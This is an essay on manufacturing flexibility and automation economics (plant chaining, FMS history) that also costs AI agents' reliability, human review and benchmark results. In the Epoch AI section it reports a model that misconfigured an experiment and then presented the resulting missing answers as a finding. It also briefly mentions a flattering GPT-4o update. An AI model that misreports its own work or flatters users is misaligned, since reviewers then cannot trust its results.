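*Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (Jordan and Graves, 1991) gives a simple example. Two plants can each make 100 units a year. Demand for each of two products is independently 50, 100 or 150 units, with equal probability. If each plant makes only one product, it sells 50 units a third of the time and 100 otherwise, so together they sell 167 on average. If both plants can make both products, they sell 178 on average. Adding 15 units of capacity to each dedicated plant would raise sales by about as much but leave more machines idle.

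The second row of this table is their example, and the other rows repeat the calculation with different demands.

| Demand for A and B | Dedicated plants sell | Flexible plants sell | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 each | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 50, 100 or 150, independent | 167 | 178 | 11 |
| 0, 100 or 200, independent | 133 | 156 | 22 |
| 50, 100 or 150, always moving in opposite directions | 167 | 200 | 33 |
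| 50, 100 or 150, always moving together | 167 | 167 | 0 |

Flexibility is worth nothing when demand is certain, and here its value doubles when the spread of demand doubles. But uncertainty alone doesn't make flexibility valuable, because if both products sell badly in the same year, there is nothing to switch to. Fine and Freund found the same pattern in their two-product case, where flexible capacity is worth most when demands move in opposite directions and least when they move together.

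The firm can also make only part of its capacity flexible. Each product in the second row always sells at least 50 units, so the firm can dedicate 50 units of capacity to each and make the remaining 100 flexible. It still sells 178 units on average, but pays the higher price for only half of its capacity.

*Investment Strategies for Flexible Resources* adds each product's profit to the problem, which can make flexibility valuable even in the last row. When both demands reach 150, a firm with flexible plants can make 150 of the more profitable product and 50 of the other.

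### Why a chain of plants is almost as good as full flexibility

Large carmakers have many more than two products and have to predict sales further ahead. Jordan of General Motors and Graves of MIT wrote that carmakers decided one to three years before production which plants could build which cars. Forecasts made that early had missed actual sales by about 40% on average, in either direction.

The main example has ten plants, each able to make 100 units, and ten products, each with an average demand of 100 units. Demand for each product has a standard deviation of 40 and stays between 20 and 180. A computer repeatedly drew random demands and assigned them to plants to sell as many units as possible. Each "link" in the table below pairs a plant with a product it can make.

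| Arrangement | Links | Expected sales | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each plant makes one product | 10 | 853 | 0% |
| Five separate pairs of plants, each pair sharing two products | 20 | 896 | 43% |
| One chain with its last link missing | 19 | 929 | 75% |
| One closed chain | 20 | 950 | 96% |
| Every plant makes every product | 100 | 954 | 100% |

In the closed chain, plant 1 makes products A and J, plant 2 makes A and B, plant 3 makes B and C, and so on around the circle. Suppose A sells better than expected and C sells worse. No plant makes both, but plant 3 can use its spare time to make more B, which frees plant 2 to make more A. In the pairs, spare capacity can move only between the two plants in each pair. The chain and the pairs have the same number of links, so the difference of 54 units comes entirely from how the links are arranged.

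Jordan and Graves then tried the idea on 16 car models and eight assembly plants, with figures adjusted to protect confidential data. Letting every plant build every car would have raised expected sales from 1.76 million to 1.92 million. That would have required 110 new links, but six well-chosen ones would have given 94% of the benefit. The products in each plant could also be fairly similar. A truck and a car can share capacity without sharing a plant if both plants can also make the same van.

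In 2000, Chrysler's PT Cruiser sold far better than expected while its minivans sold badly, but Chrysler made them on dedicated lines and could not quickly shift capacity from the minivans to the PT Cruiser. HKUST (2023) puts the lost potential revenue at about $2 billion.

Even so, the car industry as a whole made its plants less flexible between 1998 and 2006, although GM used chaining at some of its plants, according to Assembly Magazine. Ford cut the number of models it made in flexible plants from nine to three. *Do Flexibility and Chaining Really Help?* (Choudhary, Hasija and Netessine, 2018) used data from car plants to look for the reason. Their INSEAD Knowledge article, *A Potential Playbook for the Future of the Car Industry*, explains that the theoretical models had left out changeovers. A plant that switches models has to slow down, stop and build up speed again, and it pays its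 workers throughout. Some flexibility still helped, but even chaining was more than was worthwhile because of the labour hours lost in switching.

This is a serious problem for the advice to build a chain, although the arithmetic behind the chain still holds. The plants could sell the 950 units if switching were free, but where switching is expensive, the best arrangement has fewer links. Planners can also badly misjudge the benefit of flexibility if they ignore whether each product is new, established or in decline, according to *Strategic process flexibility under lifecycle demand*, though chaining held up well in the paper's numerical tests.

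### Automated circuit-board plants were less flexible in two ways out of three

So far "flexible" has meant able to make several existing products. Suarez, Cusumano and Fine, in *An Empirical Study of Manufacturing Flexibility in Printed-Circuit Board Assembly*, treated this as only one kind of flexibility. They collected data in 1991 and 1992 from 31 plants belonging to 14 electronics firms in the United States, Europe and Japan, and measured three kinds:

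- Mix flexibility combined the number of board models, the number of board sizes, the range of component densities and the number of product categories. One plant made two boards. Another made 2,002 models in 300 sizes.
- Volume flexibility was higher in plants whose monthly output varied more, but lower in plants with higher costs or more boards needing repair.
- New-product flexibility was the time from the start of a design to the first batch fit for sale, which averaged about 12 months.

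Plants with newer and more automated equipment tended to have less mix flexibility and took longer to introduce new boards. The researchers had expected the opposite because most of the assembly equipment was programmable, but managers used the programmable machines for their largest batches, as Jaikumar had seen American firms do with flexible manufacturing systems. Only volume flexibility was higher in the more automated plants. Some of that may come from how the researchers measured it, since any plant with low costs and few repairs gets a better score.

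Greater mix and new-product flexibility was associated with other practices, such as putting more workers in problem-solving groups, subcontracting more of the assembly, and using the same components in many boards. There was no sign that either kind of flexibility raised costs or defects. The sample is small and not random, so these are associations in one industry. They agree with *Flexibility and Performance* (Suarez, Cusumano and Fine, 1991), which argued that a flexible manufacturing system is only one way to get flexibility, along with broadly skilled workers and dependable suppliers.

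### Rebuilding a program or re-instructing a model

Changeovers also affect the choice between narrow software and a general model. Take the company from the previous section that processes documents. With the costs assumed there, a narrow model was cheaper than a general one above about 13.3 million documents a year, as long as the documents stayed the same. Now suppose they change n times a year, perhaps because a regulator requires another field. If each change costs b for the narrow model and a for the general model, the break-even volume rises by

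n (b − a) / (g − c)

where g and c are the running costs per document of the general and the narrow model. Suppose that labelling new examples and retraining costs $5,000, and rewriting the instructions costs $500. Then one change a year raises the break-even volume by about 3.2 million documents. With a change every month, the narrow model needs about 51 million documents a year to be worthwhile.

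If the company moves its general model from invoices to insurance claims, it has to do more than write new instructions. It also has to connect the model to the claims database, collect old claims with known answers to test it on, and decide whether it may approve payments or only read the records. A narrow program would need nearly all of the same work, so these steps make little difference to the choice between the two kinds of software.

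The cost of data connections, tests and permissions makes a large difference to the choice between software and people. In the earlier example, with a set-up cost of $1,000, the general model was cheaper than a clerk above about 1,200 documents a year. If these add $9,000 a year, that figure rises to about 12,000. A clerk who already works there has a login and a manager, and will probably ask about a claim that looks odd. Fine describes the same advantage in factories. When people assemble a product, its designer can leave some details loose because the assemblers will either work around a problem or report it.

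Testing can be the most expensive part of switching a model to a new task. To be 95% confident that the model makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of tasks, a company has to see it complete 299 randomly chosen tasks without a mistake. For documents that take a clerk two minutes each, preparing the correct answers costs about $250. For tasks that take a $60-an-hour specialist one hour each, preparing them costs about $18,000. These costs don't depend on how long the new instructions took to write.

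Companies can reduce this work by reusing parts of it. Common components helped the circuit-board plants, and a company that already has a standard way of granting permissions and connecting databases can add another task with less work. Jewell pointed out that the programmable controllers that run factory equipment are very flexible when they have no program in them, but changing them takes a lot of labour, so a good flexible system comes with standards. Similarly, a general model with no connections or tests is flexible but takes a lot of labour to adapt to a particular task.

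Jordan and Graves's chain of plants is less relevant to software. The plants gained from sharing work because spare capacity at one was otherwise useless to the others. A company that rents its models has very little idle capacity. It can run a thousand copies of a general or a narrow model this week and none the next, so both offer volume flexibility, and an unused narrow program costs little to keep. The general model's advantage is mainly that it can take on new kinds of work. Chaining applies better to human specialists, who cannot be copied. An accounting firm could train each tax specialist in one neighbouring field and get much of the benefit of a staff who can all do everything.

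### Updates that the user did not choose

A transfer line does the same job until its owner changes it. When a company rents a general model, the vendor decides when to replace it with a new version, and each replacement is a changeover for every customer whose work depends on the model.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On a set of programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor objected, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), that this did not show that the model had become worse at programming. The newer version had added text around its code, such as formatting marks, and the test did not measure whether the code itself was correct.

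The objection is right about the model's ability, but if a company had fed those answers straight into another program, its system would still have broken. Although these versions of GPT-4 are long obsolete, a better model can also give its answer in a form that the next program does not expect.

Updates can change a model's manner too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days after it made the model overly flattering and agreeable. An update can also make a job more expensive even when the vendor cuts a price, as happened with Fable 5.1.

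A company that runs forty jobs on one general model has to recheck all forty when the model changes, whereas forty separate programs would rarely change in the same week. If each task has a definite answer, a computer can rerun the old tests at little cost, but if the tasks produce reports or designs, someone has to read the new versions. Some changes also require a new safety review.

Vendors often let customers stay on a fixed, dated version of a model for a while, so they can test the next version before losing the old one. A company that runs an open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes. Like the owner of a machine tool, it decides when to change over, but it goes without newer models' improvements and price cuts until it is ready to pay for the next changeover.

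## Reliability, checking and the division of work between machine and person

Early flexible manufacturing systems often failed to do their job even after somebody had set them up, a problem that the comparisons of cost and changeover so far have left out. In the 1970s, vendors promised efficient systems that could make many kinds of part and run without people. According to Whitney, engineers generally solved the problems they had expected, such as programming the machines quickly and placing parts and tools accurately, but scheduling and reliability were serious obstacles that they had not expected.

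### Two systems from the same builder

Sundstrand, an American machine-tool builder, made its first flexible manufacturing system for Ingersoll-Rand. Six machines stood around a conveyor loop that carried parts on pallets. Each machine had room for one part waiting to be machined and one finished part. According to Whitney, the system "basically ran itself".

Sundstrand's next system, built for Caterpillar around 1976, had twelve machines in a line and two carriers on a single rail. To save money, the planners left out the waiting places, which cost $75,000 each, or $1.8 million for two at every machine. Without them, a machine that finished a part had to hold it until a carrier came. Each carrier could hold only one part, so it could not arrive with the next part and leave with the finished one, and the carriers could not pass each other. Whitney compares them to "two one-arm paper hangers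 sharing the same crutch". The line's operating problems were hard enough that Richard Wysk, later a professor, made them the subject of his PhD.

Even if all twelve machines had worked perfectly, the line would still have disappointed its owner. Flexibility also caused trouble, because owners tried to make too many kinds of part on one system. A part might need about ten tools at a single station, so the computer had to schedule the tools as well as the parts. Some engineers worked on adaptive control, which speeds up cutting when the metal is soft and the tool is sharp. Whitney calls this effort misplaced, because the machines already spent most of their time waiting and faster cutting only made them wait longer.

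Japanese manufacturers made these systems reliable enough in the 1980s and 1990s. In the mid-1980s Yamazaki Mazak built a machine-tool factory that could run at night with the lights off. It consisted of many simple cells with identical machines, tools and tasks. Broken cutting tools were the main obstacle to running unattended, so at night the machines took shallower cuts at lower speed, and the tools stopped breaking. If the night cuts were 30% slower, eight unattended hours would still do as much work as 5.6 hours in the daytime, whereas a broken tool could stop its machine until somebody arrived.

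### How failures multiply

Suppose a production line has twenty stations with no room for parts to wait between them. If each station works 99% of the time and they fail independently, all twenty work at once, and the line runs, only about 82% of the time (0.99^20). The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that has to get every step of a task right. If a task takes a hundred steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes about 37% of its tasks.

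| Success at each step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

If enough parts can wait in buffers between the factory line's stations, a stopped station no longer stops its neighbours, and the line's output approaches that of its worst station, which here is 99%. But buffers don't fix badly made parts. If fifty parts are waiting between a drill and the inspector, the drill can spoil fifty parts before anyone notices.

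An agent's closest equivalent to a buffer is a copy of its work saved after each step. Suppose the agent in the example keeps trying until it completes the task. If it discovers mistakes only at the end and starts over each time, it takes about 273 steps on average. If it notices each mistake immediately but still has to start over, it takes about 173. If it can go back to the last saved step, it takes about 101.

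All of this depends on noticing the mistake. The next table assumes the agent can retry each step once, but only when it notices that the step has failed.

| Share of failures the agent notices | Chance of getting all 100 steps right |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| All | 99% |

An agent that notices 90% of its failures and retries them does as well as one that gets 99.9% of its steps right without any retries. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps therefore gives too low an estimate for agents that can run their own code or look at a screen to see whether a click worked.

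It can also be too optimistic about retries, because it assumes that the second attempt has the same 99% chance of success as the first, when a machine that misreads the drawing will misread it again. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, running each model three times per task, for a total of 63 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once, so one task accounts for three of its five failures. If failures were independent, the chance of any task failing all three times would have been only about 1%. The sample is small, but it suggests that a perfect checker with unlimited retries could have rescued only two of the five failures.

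A second model from another company might be a better checker, since it might misread different things, but models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move*, by Toloka, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, reports on agents given tasks that required them to follow company policies. When two models from different developers failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. A second model will still catch some mistakes, but a company that multiplies the two models' failure rates together will greatly underestimate how often both fail.

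### Easy questions and long tasks

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. This is a much stricter standard than getting a question right once, since a model that answers correctly 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of answering correctly a hundred times in a row. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best score in December 2026 was 92.4%, by a competitor's model.

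Results on long tasks vary widely with the work and the grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks. If such a task takes a hundred steps, that score is equivalent to about 99.7% reliability per step, counting mistakes the agent repaired as successes. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 and scored 65.7%. The extra speed is useful if somebody is waiting for the result, but, as with adaptive control, it makes little difference if the result will sit in a reviewer's inbox until the next day.

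Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 has the highest score in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, 75.5% (±4.7 points), on tasks in investment banking, law and consulting that would take a professional several hours. Scores are much lower on private company code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and software on code the company licensed from real businesses. Each combination made eight attempts at each of ten tasks, such as correcting billing or moving customers to a new system. Fable 5.1 came first, succeeding in 31 of its 80 runs (38.8%).

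The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%. Part of that gain came from better software around the models.

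*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers eleven fields, such as chip design and finance. The firm chose tasks meant to be difficult even for the best models, and the top score was 12% when the test was introduced. Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), by the same three writers and a colleague, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead on the test's 206 tasks, though it was weak at software engineering.

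How a test scores partly finished work can affect the result more than which model is tested. Rox, which sells software to sales teams, tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026), most of the leading models scored between 85% and 91% on average but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. These figures are consistent, because a model with an 89% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements has about a 31% chance of meeting all ten.

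### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI models can do its employees' jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the same standard that Epoch uses for its staff, with a list of requirements for each task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

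Some of the failures were hard to see in the finished work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities, which a reviewer who read only the write-up could easily have believed.

Epoch graded another six models by hand in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The best average still rose by about 17 points in a month, if the two rounds of grading are comparable. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. The models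 also tended to rate their own output above better work by people, which makes them poor at checking their own work.

Epoch is one small organisation with high standards and an unusual line of work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones, and many employers have more clearly defined tasks than Epoch does. Epoch had also dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

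### Robots that fail every 25 minutes

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model and described a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz, in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on production lines with 96% success. If the robot makes one pick a minute, it fails about every 25 minutes, or about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. If a person needs two minutes to fix each failure, one robot takes up about 38 minutes of that person's shift. The same person could look after several robots, at least as many as the four per worker in Whitney's cost example.

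To have a 90% chance of making 480 picks unattended overnight without a failure, the robot could fail only about once in 4,600 picks. It now fails more than 180 times as often. Engineers may not have to make it that reliable, though. If the robot can leave a badly gripped part in a bin and carry on, a 4% failure rate reduces the night's output by 4%. If a dropped part jams the conveyor, the plant could lose nearly the whole night's output. Mazak's engineers slowed their cuts to prevent the failure that stopped the machine, and a car plant could give its robot only parts that it rarely drops or that do no harm when dropped.

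General language models can also control robots, but so far less reliably. Artificial Analysis had several of them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

### What checking costs

A model that fails often can still save money if somebody checks its work. Suppose an employer first tries the model, a reviewer looks at the result, and a person does the task from the beginning if the result is bad. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the average cost of a task is

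C(model) + C(review) + (1 − p) C(person)

where p is the probability that the model's work is good enough. This is cheaper than simply giving the task to the person if

p > (C(model) + C(review)) / C(person)

If the model costs $1, the review $15 and the person $60, using the model saves money only if p is above 16/60, or about 27%. The model's price hardly matters here, since the threshold would still be 25% if the model were free.

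In 2025, OpenAI's *GDPval* tested AI models on tasks that professionals from 44 occupations drew from their own work. Other professionals compared the models' results with an expert's. An expert's work on a task cost about $361 on average, and reviewing a model's attempt cost about $86. Without the review, GPT-5 would have looked hundreds of times cheaper than the expert. OpenAI also calculated the cost of trying the model once, reviewing the result, and having the expert do the task if the result wasn't good enough. GPT-5 matched or beat the expert about 39% of the time, so this cost $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $306, a saving of 15%. In December 2025 OpenAI reported a rate of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which would raise the saving to 47%. Even a perfect model would save no more than 76% if someone still had to review every result.

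Results since then depend heavily on the task. This table combines the $1, $15 and $60 figures from above with success rates from the tests already described. Real tasks in these fields cost different amounts, so only the differences between the rows mean much.

| Test | Best success rate | Average cost, against $60 for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tasks, November 2026 | 0% | $76 |
| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | 15.8% | $67 |
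| Rox's sales tasks | about 30% | $58 |
| Real-SWE | 38.8% | $53 |
| Ruby on Rails tasks | 92% | $21 |

Test results probably overstate the models' abilities in one respect, because the tasks are set out in advance, while in an office someone first has to work out what the task is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but do not think high scores would show that AI could do a whole job.

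In another respect, the formula overstates the cost of using the models, because it assumes that every failed attempt is discarded. If a person can repair a bad result for $30, the average cost is $16 + (1 − p) × $30, which is below $60 even if the model never gets anything completely right. This could be true of Epoch's tasks, but an employer cannot tell from the success rate alone whether a draft that meets 82% of the requirements is a good start or would take more work to fix than starting over.

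The cost of review also varies more than any other term. If a company has automatic tests that can check a program for ten cents, the threshold drops from 27% to under 2%, and a model that succeeds one time in six is well worth trying. Checking a legal opinion, however, may require researching the question again. Review then costs about as much as the work itself, and no model can save money if someone checks its output properly.

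### Errors that the reviewer misses

Reviewers also let errors through, especially when most of the work they see is good. Suppose they catch a share d of the bad results, and each one they miss costs the employer L. The average cost becomes

C(model) + C(review) + (1 − p) × [d C(person) + (1 − d) L]

The employer can also skip the review and accept every error, at a cost of C(model) + (1 − p) L. With the same prices as before and a reviewer who catches 90% of bad results, the cheapest arrangement depends on p as follows:

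| Cost of a missed error | Person alone | Model with a reviewer | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | p below 41% | 41% to 88% | above 88% |
| $1,000 | below 71% | 71% to 98.2% | above 98.2% |
| $10,000 | below 96% | 96% to 99.8% | above 99.8% |

A gain of two percentage points in reliability near the top of the scale can be worth more than a gain of ten in the middle. When a missed error costs $1,000, a model right 80% of the time saves a little money, and one right 98% of the time saves about two-thirds of the person's cost. At 99.9%, the employer can stop reviewing the work, and the average cost falls from $16 to $2. Whitney describes the same sequence in factories, where high reliability allowed plants to run unattended, which made them productive.

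A fair comparison also has to include the mistakes people make. If a person working alone makes a $1,000 error on 2% of tasks, the threshold for using the model with a reviewer drops from 71% to about 63%.

The hardest errors to catch are often omissions. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from a company that supplies training data to AI developers, describes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. A reviewer who checked every statement in the answer would have found nothing wrong, but the agent did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so delaying the sale past then could cost her the tax break.

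### When it pays to automate only part of a task

The checking formula treats the model's reliability as fixed, but an employer can often pay for more of it through more training data or a bigger model. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), by Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, mostly at MIT and IBM, calculates how much reliability a firm should buy in computer vision, the field of AI that interprets images.

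Their model begins with a task that people do now. A share δ of the work depends on sight, and an AI system can take over a fraction r of that share. The firm chooses the system's accuracy to minimise

(1 − δr) × present labour cost + cost of the AI system

Higher accuracy raises r, which saves labour, but it also raises the cost of the system. To find out how steeply the cost rises, Li and colleagues trained an existing vision model for new classification tasks in 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories, and recorded its improvement during training. Each extra unit of data or computing helped less than the one before. The cost of accuracy is therefore convex, meaning it rises faster and faster as accuracy approaches perfection.

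The harder step is to turn accuracy into hours of labour. Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a task has n equally likely answers, its entropy H is the natural logarithm of n, which is 0.69 for a yes-or-no question and 6.2 for a choice among 500 species. An AI system reduces the uncertainty to some lower level, H(AI), and a person does the rest of the work to bring it down to H(required), the level at which people normally do the task. Then

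r = (H − H(AI)) / (H − H(required))

and r cannot exceed 1. For instance, if the required level for a yes-or-no question is 0.10 and the system reaches 0.20, it saves 0.49/0.59, or 83%, of the person's time on the visual part. This step assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. Psychologists have found such a relationship in reaction times since the 1950s, though a quick choice between buttons is rather different from a day's work.

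In their calculations, a system with a small training effort saved 80% of the labour on a yes-or-no task. A medium effort, with four times the data and a hundred times the training computation, raised this to 91%. For a task with 500 categories, the same increase in effort raised the saving from 35% to 75%. On the yes-or-no task, a firm can get most of the benefit cheaply and then has to decide whether the last 9% is worth much more money.

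Three outcomes are possible. If each gain in accuracy up to the required level saves more in labour than it costs, the firm automates the whole visual part. If further gains start to cost more than they save before that level, the firm stops there and people finish the work. If even a basic system costs more than it would save, the firm leaves the task to people.

To estimate how common each outcome is, Li and colleagues took 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations from a US government database. They asked 3,778 people how often workers make mistakes on these tasks and how often someone guessing blindfolded would be wrong. GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgements each task involved and how many categories each had, and five researchers checked its estimates. The table shows the results as shares of the pay that goes to the visual work.

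| Who shares one AI system | Worth automating | Fully | Partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in one occupation at one firm | 10.8% | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| The same occupation across the US economy | 99.6% | 95.8% | 3.8% |

Sharing a system spreads the cost of building it over more work, and even sharing within one industry raises the total to 96.7%. Automating all of this visual work would affect less than 4% of total US pay.

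### Does partial automation last?

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this within single firms, where partial automation makes up nearly four-fifths of what is worth automating. But across the whole economy their results support the opposite conclusion, because once everyone shares a system, it is worth paying for almost complete accuracy, and partial automation nearly disappears.

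Falling prices have much the same effect as sharing. If an AI system becomes a hundred times cheaper, one firm can justify buying what previously only a hundred similar firms together could. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an Epoch AI report which found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Cheaper computing does not reduce every cost in Li and colleagues' model. Their fixed cost is mainly engineers' salaries, and companies also pay people to label data. But general AI models reduce these costs too, because a firm can often instruct one instead of training its own, and many customers share the cost of building it. The 10.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to what firms will do with general models.

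The calibration has other limits. The survey dates from late 2023, and its respondents were online panel members who said they knew the occupation, which is a loose definition of an expert. The largest model in the experiments had 88 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Li and colleagues acknowledge that very large models would fully automate tasks of reasonable complexity, but say they left them out because most industrial vision tasks are simple. They expect the same reasoning to hold for language models. Diminishing returns probably apply there too, but a contract or a research plan is not a choice from a fixed list, so it is unclear how to measure its entropy or how much work remains when a draft is 82% right.

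The entropy measure also leaves out most of the cost of checking. In the model, a system that does 93% of the work leaves people with the other 7%. That is realistic if the system can identify the doubtful cases and send only those to a person. Otherwise, somebody has to review every case, which costs far more than doing 7% of the work. This makes partial automation less attractive than it appears from Li and colleagues' figures, and gives employers more reason to wait until they can do without the reviewer.

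Expensive errors, by contrast, delay automation. Li and colleagues count only the labour that a system saves, and require the system to be as accurate as a typical worker. In the table with missed errors, an employer who would lose $200 from a mistake starts using the model with a reviewer when it fails 59% of the time and drops the reviewer when it fails 12% of the time. The failure rate has to fall by a factor of five between those two points, or by a factor of 25 if a mistake costs $10,000. If failure rates halve at a steady pace, the employer facing the $10,000 loss starts using the model later and keeps the reviewer about twice as long.

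The last failures are also expensive to remove at any given time. The analyst firm Signal65 calculated that $100 buys 1,295 correct tasks from Qwen3.8-27B, a small Chinese model, but only 41 from Fable 5.1. It describes Fable's premium as the price of removing the last seven failures per hundred tasks. That looks like the convex cost curve, but Toloka's figures show that the curve can move quickly. In its test, Fable 5 was the most reliable model at $4.24 a task, while the older Claude Opus 4.7 cost $7.22 a task and did worse. A firm that stopped at partial automation because the next few points of reliability were too expensive might have got them a few months later for less than it was already paying.

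For a single, well-defined task, partial automation seems to be a temporary stage, though a long one where mistakes are expensive. The same conclusion doesn't carry over to whole jobs, because "full automation" in Li and colleagues' model covers only the visual part of a task. In one of their examples, a delivery driver inspecting a van makes about twenty yes-or-no visual judgements, such as whether there is enough oil. A camera system that gets each judgement right 99% of the time would get all twenty right on about 82% of vans, as with the line of twenty stations. Even if the system were perfect, the driver would still have to listen to the engine and feel the tyres, and could check the oil while standing there at little extra cost.

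## How flexible automation spread in factories, and why results differed

Numerical control went on sale in 1954, but small machine shops had little use for it until the late 1970s. Flexible manufacturing systems caused much more excitement in the 1980s but ended up being used only in a niche. Industrial robots, which date from about 1960, began to spread widely only in the 1990s and are still spreading. In each case, a few factories had the machines working decades before most others bought them, and factories with similar machines got very different results.

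### Numerical control was too expensive and too hard to program

The Servomechanisms Laboratory at MIT built the first numerically controlled machine tool in the early 1950s, under a US Air Force contract. According to Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, the Air Force wanted helicopter rotor parts so precise that even skilled machinists had trouble making them. MIT's machine was extremely precise and versatile, but too expensive to sell commercially. The early buyers were mostly aircraft makers. Many worked under cost-plus contracts, in which the government pays a firm's costs plus a profit, so the price of a machine mattered less to them than to other manufacturers.

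Programming was the other obstacle. Whitney explains that MIT designed its system for complex parts that a tool has to approach along five axes, and gave it an abstract programming language. The project rejected a simpler method, record playback, in which a machinist makes one part by hand while the machine records the movements so it can repeat them. A small shop that mostly drilled plates and cut simple pockets didn't need five axes and probably had nobody who could write the programs. Whitney says the market among such shops stayed open for two decades.

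Japanese toolmakers filled this gap, at first with less precise machines. American machines had sensors that measured the position of the cutting edge, so the controller could correct errors. Japanese toolmakers left out the sensors and relied on the tool to move as instructed. Their machines weren't precise enough for aircraft, but they were much cheaper and worked well enough for many other products. Japan also had many small and medium-sized manufacturers who wanted lathes, and its government encouraged toolmakers to build up volume at home before exporting.

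In the mid-1970s microprocessors replaced the special hardware in the controllers. This made controllers cheaper and sensors cheap to add, so the cheaper machines could be precise too. In the late 1970s Fanuc, a Japanese company that had started out making motors, put its robot controllers on simple machine tools. Operators could program and simulate a job with simple graphical controls. Whitney credits Fanuc with serving small manufacturers for the first time, and with driving General Electric, Honeywell and Allen-Bradley out of the controls business. By 1981 Japan had more than 60% of the world market for computer-controlled lathes, and the United States had about 10%.

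Computer numerical control (CNC) then spread at very different speeds from one kind of tool to another. These dates come from the export records that Boustan and colleagues collected:

| Tool | Exporter | When CNC reached half of exports by value |
|---|---|---|
| Lathes | Japan | 1976 |
| Milling machines | Japan | about 1980 |
| Boring machines | Germany | 1980 |
| Boring and drilling machines | Japan | about 1984 |
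| Grinding machines | Japan | about 1992 |
| Mechanical presses | Germany | 2010 |

Part of the reason was technical, since grinding is harder to automate than milling or drilling. CNC reached wood and plastics several decades after metal, because these materials are less regular and react differently to heat. The speed of adoption in an industry therefore depended on the tools it already used. Boustan and colleagues estimate that CNC had reached about 38% of the value of the tools in aircraft manufacturing by 1990, and about 25% in motor vehicles. Aircraft plants relied on boring and milling machines, which changed early, while car plants had more gear-cutting machines, which changed late. (These are estimates from each industry's tools in 1958 and from later exports. Nobody counted the machines in the plants every year.)

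### A few hundred flexible manufacturing systems

The most careful counts of flexible manufacturing systems (FMS), which linked several such machines, came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria with members from both sides of the Cold War. Sheinin and Tchijov (1987) estimated in *Flexible Manufacturing Systems (FMS)* that the world had about 230 to 250 systems by 1986, with 28% in the United States, 25% in Japan and 15% in the United Kingdom.

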